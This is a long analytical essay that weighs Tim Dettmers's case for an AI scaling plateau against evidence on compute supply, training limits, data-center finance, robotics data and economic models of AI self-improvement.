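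On a rough estimate from these figures, chips and algorithms together would still raise effective compute about fourfold a year if budgets stopped growing. If chips stopped improving too, as Dettmers expects, algorithms alone would raise it 2.8-fold a year. Both numbers are probably too high, because researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms, a possibility Thompson and colleagues raised in 2020. Even so, progress would continue at a slower rate.

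Another source of growth, longer training runs, is nearing its end. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Beyond a certain length, a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

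Fu also replies that models lag behind hardware. Building a cluster, training a model on it and releasing the model all take time, so the models of December 2025 reflected older chips. According to Together AI's summary of his essay, clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had not "fully entered the equation yet". A disappointing model in 2025 would therefore be evidence about clusters from a year or two earlier, which matters because Dettmers took Gemini as a possible sign of a plateau.

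According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in September 2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the power of 1.5 million H100s. Running for three months at 40% utilization, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The hardware for a run ten times that size therefore already exists, though its owners may prefer to use it for many smaller jobs.

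### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph make the most careful case that moving data will limit scaling. In their model of a three-month run on H100-era equipment, utilization starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible.

A model has to process each batch of text, layer by layer, and correct its parameters before starting the next batch. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text does little to change the correction. They then have to divide each batch among more GPUs, so each GPU does less work per batch and spends more of its time exchanging data.

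Above 10²⁸ FLOP, adding GPUs still helps, but less. Ten times as many might do about five times as much work. There is also an upper limit, because every multiplication and exchange of data takes a minimum time, estimated at about 9 microseconds. Once these delays take up all the available training time, adding GPUs no longer helps. With batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, this happens at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the delay, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

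Colossus 2 could get halfway to 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Meta's planned Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could slightly exceed 10²⁸ in the same time. Data movement may therefore begin to make training runs less efficient at about the time Dettmers's deadline passes, but they would still be far from infeasible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that faster connections between servers, already on sale in 2024, would postpone the loss of efficiency to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

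Electricity and chip supply may limit scaling sooner. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded in 2024 that power was the tightest constraint, followed by chip supply, and that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4.

Data centers take long enough to build that near-term capacity is fairly predictable. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of those opening before December 2027 were already under construction by December 2026. In autumn 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction and expected 50 to open in 2027. It was less confident about 2028 and named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk.

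### The forecast after one year

Dettmers's "one, maybe two more years" ends in December 2027 at the latest. Halfway through, the supply of computing power is still growing exponentially, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

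Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long if the supply of AI computing power grows only 2.5-fold. Leading developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that starts with an eighth of the supply and doubles its share every year has all of it after three years. This limit, which comes more from factories and money than from physics, is a better reason to expect a slowdown around the end of the decade than anything in Dettmers's essay.

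Meanwhile, models improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

METR's time horizons rose too. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The horizons of the two models are only loosely comparable, because METR has added much longer tasks to its test. A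 tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organization gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. These are serious gaps, but neither result looks like a plateau.

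It is harder to determine how much of the improvement came from scale. Larger pretraining runs, in which models learn from text, cannot explain most of it. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. The task-length formula also supports this conclusion. The time horizon grew 17-fold in about 15 months, from GPT-5's level to a working week, while training compute would have grown about 7.5-fold on the long-run trend. If errors had fallen only in proportion to reducible loss, which falls with compute at an exponent of 1/6, the horizon would have grown by 40%.

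Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for much of the difference. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

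AI may also be speeding up AI research. Progress on Anthropic's internal benchmark index became 1.9 times faster after October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of this but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

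If "scaling" means only pretraining on more text, Dettmers may have been partly right that it was giving disappointing returns in 2025. But reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a lot of computing power, so their gains should not be counted as progress without scale. The capabilities index fits his rule, since it has risen linearly while training compute has grown exponentially. Yet during that rise, agents went from failing almost all freelance projects to completing about two in five.

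Dettmers looks more likely to be proved right by the end of 2027 because of money and local politics than because of physics. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to cover the rest from savings, loans or new shares. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed a sharp fall in technology stocks on 5 November partly to doubts about that financing. On 3 November, US voters had sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Votes and loan terms can stop a project that is physically possible, but both can change.

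### Whether data centers could become a liability

Dettmers thinks the construction boom is reasonable while demand for inference grows, but risky. If research and better software improve models more than scale does, he writes, expensive hardware becomes "a liability and not an asset". He points to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which had built models close to the best with far fewer resources. He preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding.

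Today only a company with many customers can keep a large group of linked GPUs busy. Dettmers believes better software could let small operators serve a model of about 300 billion parameters just as efficiently. Free models would then compete with the leading laboratories' models on price, and some operators might switch from Nvidia's GPUs to Huawei's Ascend chips.

By late 2026 small laboratories were only slightly behind the leading ones. Epoch AI found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights on its index of hacking skills, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for other skills. A lead of half a year leaves little time to earn back the cost of a data center that takes two years to build. The switch in chips has also begun. In October, SemiAnalysis described DeepSeek's support for Ascend chips.

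Yet a laboratory can lose its lead without its hardware losing value, because free models need chips too. For example, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists the rival developer Anthropic as its user. The chips would become a liability only if total demand for computing fell short of supply. Better software could cause that by letting each chip do more, but so far cheaper AI has brought more use. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. After DeepSeek's advances, Epoch AI argued that efficiency tends to encourage investment, though it said demand could eventually level off, as it did for personal computers and smartphones. If that happened, companies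 that have borrowed to build would be the most exposed.

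## Physical work, self-improvement and the spread of useful AI

Dettmers would not expect AGI even if computing power kept growing, partly because his definition of AGI includes economically meaningful work in the physical world. He complains that people in the Bay Area leave out physical tasks when he asks them to define AGI.

### Physical work and the meaning of AGI

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. The 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*, quoted on the blog Daily Planet, requires only that an AI match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She expects AI to meet some definitions long before others because its abilities are so uneven.

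If AGI is defined by cognitive ability alone, the robotics argument no longer applies, and Dettmers has to rely on the limits of computing. A system that could do all the world's programming, accounting and theoretical science but could not fix a pipe would fail his test for AGI, but it would still change most people's lives.

Dettmers justifies his definition by saying that physical tasks make up the largest economic sector. Official statistics don't support this as stated. By the World Bank's figures, services produce more than 60% of world output, while industry and agriculture together produce about a third. But these categories are based on employers, not tasks, and the service sector includes cooks, drivers and cleaners. Occupations are a better guide. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2023, transport, food preparation, production, construction, repair, cleaning,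 farming and healthcare support account for about 60 million of 152 million jobs, or 40%, but only a little over a quarter of wages.

Physical work is therefore a large part of the economy, which is a problem for the next step in Dettmers's argument. He writes that factories are already automated and that the remaining tasks are "not economically meaningful". His examples are sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, which takes him two minutes. Yet workers in the American occupations above earn about $2.7 trillion a year. Some of that work may never be worth giving to a robot, but we can infer little from his examples about trucking, building or care. A machine may also be able to do a task that is unprofitable to automate.

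His stronger argument is that robots learn according to scaling laws like those of language models, and that physical-world data costs too much to collect. Researchers have found such laws, but some of the results are encouraging for robotics. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Success in unfamiliar settings followed a rough power law in the number of environments and objects used in training, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for robots to do two tasks in new places with about 90% success.

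Data for a single simple task can thus be cheap, but a general-purpose robot needs far more variety. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model (2025) on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen, though not reliably. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 a week. At an assumed $50 an hour, that collection would cost about $14 million, far less than the budget of a leading language model. But a language model may train on 10 trillion tokens, and a person would need about 800 million hours to speak that many. If robots need experience on that scale, it would cost some $40 billion at the same rate, which would support Dettmers's argument. Nobody knows whether they need that much, and an hour of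 video and movement carries much more information than an hour of speech.

General-purpose robots were still rare at the start of 2026. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, more than half of them in China, and nearly all were specialized machines. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had finished an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its robots loaded metal parts for welding. 1X was taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have people operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. The rarity of general-purpose robots fits Dettmers's view that specialized machines win in factories, but it is weak evidence about what robots will be able to do in ten years.

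### Why ideas get harder to find

Dettmers argues that an AI improving itself would need resources like any other researcher, and that each improvement would take more of them than the last. This case against superintelligence does not depend on robots. Part of his reasoning is that as a field fills up, nearly every new idea is related to an old one. Independent ideas can multiply each other's effect, but related ideas overlap, and an idea that builds on another usually only refines it. He cites a theoretical physicist who told him that all work in the field is now either incremental refinement or made-up problems.

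The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and found that this measure of research productivity had fallen in almost every area they studied. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s, or about 5% a year. In semiconductors, keeping up Moore's law in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

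These figures confirm that ideas get harder to find, but they do not support the rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Transistor counts doubled about every two years over that period, about 21 times in all, while research effort doubled only about four times. The industry needed exponentially growing resources, but its progress was also exponential, at a much faster rate.

### When self-improvement speeds up

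Economists who study self-improving AI build diminishing returns into their models. In a common version, the level of technology *A* grows at the rate

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps; it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

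Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both cases in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one case, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, one and a half times as many.

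| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if it rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress fades in only one. In the other, each doubling comes so much faster than the last that efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop applying before then. Diminishing returns therefore rule out runaway improvement only if they are steep enough, whereas Dettmers thinks their existence is sufficient.

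Eth and Davidson measure this with the ratio *r* = λ/β, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, but it could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and AI software becomes about 30 times better in the first year. With the same first doubling and an *r* of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

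Semiconductors, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, have a high ratio. Transistor counts doubled 21 times while research effort doubled four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of 5 to 7 for the price of computing. These figures are probably too high, because some of the gains came from manufacturing experience and larger factories. Chips also can't design and build their successors unaided. But the example shows that the ratio can be well above 1 even when research productivity falls sharply.

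The estimates for software are closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other algorithms were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for solvers of logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson settle on roughly 1 to 4 for AI software, after allowing up to a doubling for improvements made after training and perhaps another for new capabilities. Both adjustments are largely based on judgment.

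### Whether AI research needs more chips

All those estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily research effort can substitute for computing power. If it can do so easily, for instance through better-designed experiments, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If it cannot, a shortage of chips will hold back even millions of AI researchers, and an explosion can occur only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

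They estimated this by checking how the mix of staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when it cannot at all. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models. Although chips had become cheaper, an experiment at full size had become more expensive because the largest models had grown so fast.

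The two results imply opposite answers, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in the second estimate. It is also unclear whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms reduce the compute that any given experiment needs. But if the useful experiments are always near the size of the best current model, they will still take up the same share of the available chips. AI would then have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

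The most recent estimate of how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. To reach the threshold, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

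For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was near zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. By this rough calculation, AI is not yet improving itself fast enough, even if the engineers' figure, which is probably inflated, is correct. But the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

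### Thorstad's more careful case

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defends a conclusion close to Dettmers's with fewer assumptions. He argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice. He does not claim that such an explosion is physically impossible, and he is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence.

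That would take many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad argues that even mildly diminishing returns add up over them. A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole is only ten times faster. He also warns against assuming that growth will continue because it has been fast so far. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite in 2026.

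Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that more intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was somewhat more capable than the average person and designed a computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made.

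Dettmers also cites findings that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. This argument is less convincing because, as with scaling laws, what counts as linear depends on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. The same chess gains look exponential when measured by those odds.

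Thorstad's case against unlimited growth is strong, but few defenders now need growth to be unlimited. Eth and Davidson also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy because it assumes improvement "without bound". But a system that stopped improving far above human ability would still be superintelligent, and he doesn't show that the limit is near the human level.

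### Filling gaps or extending the frontier

Dettmers allows that superintelligence could fill "gaps in capability" but not extend the frontier, so its gains would be incremental. He adds that within an established field "no meaningful innovation is possible because most things have already been thought".

This claim faced a hard test in mathematics in 2026. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in one of the most heavily studied parts of the subject. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and a computer checked every step. The communities behind Lean, the language of the proof, certified it as correct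 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A month earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had long assumed that the time needed grows essentially with the square of the list's length. The paper showed that the exponent can be 1.9992 instead of 2. According to an October 2026 note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The paper also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

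Both results extended the frontier of human knowledge, and both came from old, heavily studied fields, so Dettmers's claim is wrong as a general claim about ideas. The 3SUM result also shows that a major discovery can have almost no practical effect. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent by itself reduces the work by less than 2%. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without building anything, while a new kind of memory chip has to be made in a factory and tested for months. AI may help to design the chip, contrary to what Dettmers writes, but his claim that manufacturing will not speed up to match is better supported.

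AI research falls somewhere in between. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, unaided, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. The low success rate on serving code is surprising if, as Dettmers thinks, such systems need "very little creativity", only time and careful engineering.

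Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where Dettmers would be right about gaps. Suppose two parts of an AI system each use half of its computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing at all, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. They consider such spurts likely, and they think AI progress could speed up in areas where answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does in the wider economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that more efficient AI and more capable AI help research in different ways. More efficient AI does more of the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only humans can do. Research would become fully automated by filling gaps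 in this second sense, so filling gaps isn't a harmless alternative to self-improvement.

### Spreading useful AI

Dettmers expects AI's value to come from its use throughout the economy. He thinks American companies are betting that whoever builds the strongest model will win everything, while China subsidizes applications and settles for models that are good enough. China's government does have such a policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Whether China is ahead in practice depends on the estimate. A Chinese government agency put generative AI use at 36.5% of the population in mid-2025, while Microsoft estimated about 16% for China later that year and 28% for the United States.

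Dettmers is right that adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Dettmers himself has adopted AI much faster, in line with his advice to leave more than 90% of code and text to agents. In January 2026 he wrote that he could finish a blog post in about three hours instead of days, and a four-page grant proposal in an hour and a half by answering an agent's questions aloud. This is consistent with his essay, since AI can be very useful without being AGI. But much of the work he hands over is the general mental work that other people use to define AGI.

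Dettmers judges each use of AI by the time it saves after subtracting the time needed to build and supervise it, a habit from three years in industrial automation in Germany. His email system failed that test. He spent more than 100 hours on it, then timed himself and found that ordinary Gmail was faster, because he still had to read the messages and check the agent's drafts. He sees this as a lesson about processes, but it is also about capability, because an agent he could trust without checking would have saved the time. Better models and wider use are therefore harder to separate than his contrast between America and China suggests.

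Dettmers and Fu largely agree about AI's usefulness, and The MAD Podcast labels that part of their January conversation "Convergence". Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers the "final boss" of programming, and compared directing them to managing interns. Together AI also presents this work as proof that current models are useful. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to run, so this is a small, human-guided case of AI improving AI. The gains are limited, though, because a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

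Dettmers's research shows how useful AI could spread without enormous budgets. His team's method, SERA, adapts a model with 32 billion parameters to a company's private code. A larger model generated 7,000 training examples in 19 GPU-days, and the smaller model trained on them matched it. With more data, the smaller model did better than the larger one on that code. A small company could afford this, but the method still requires a capable larger model to generate the examples, and someone has to train that model first.
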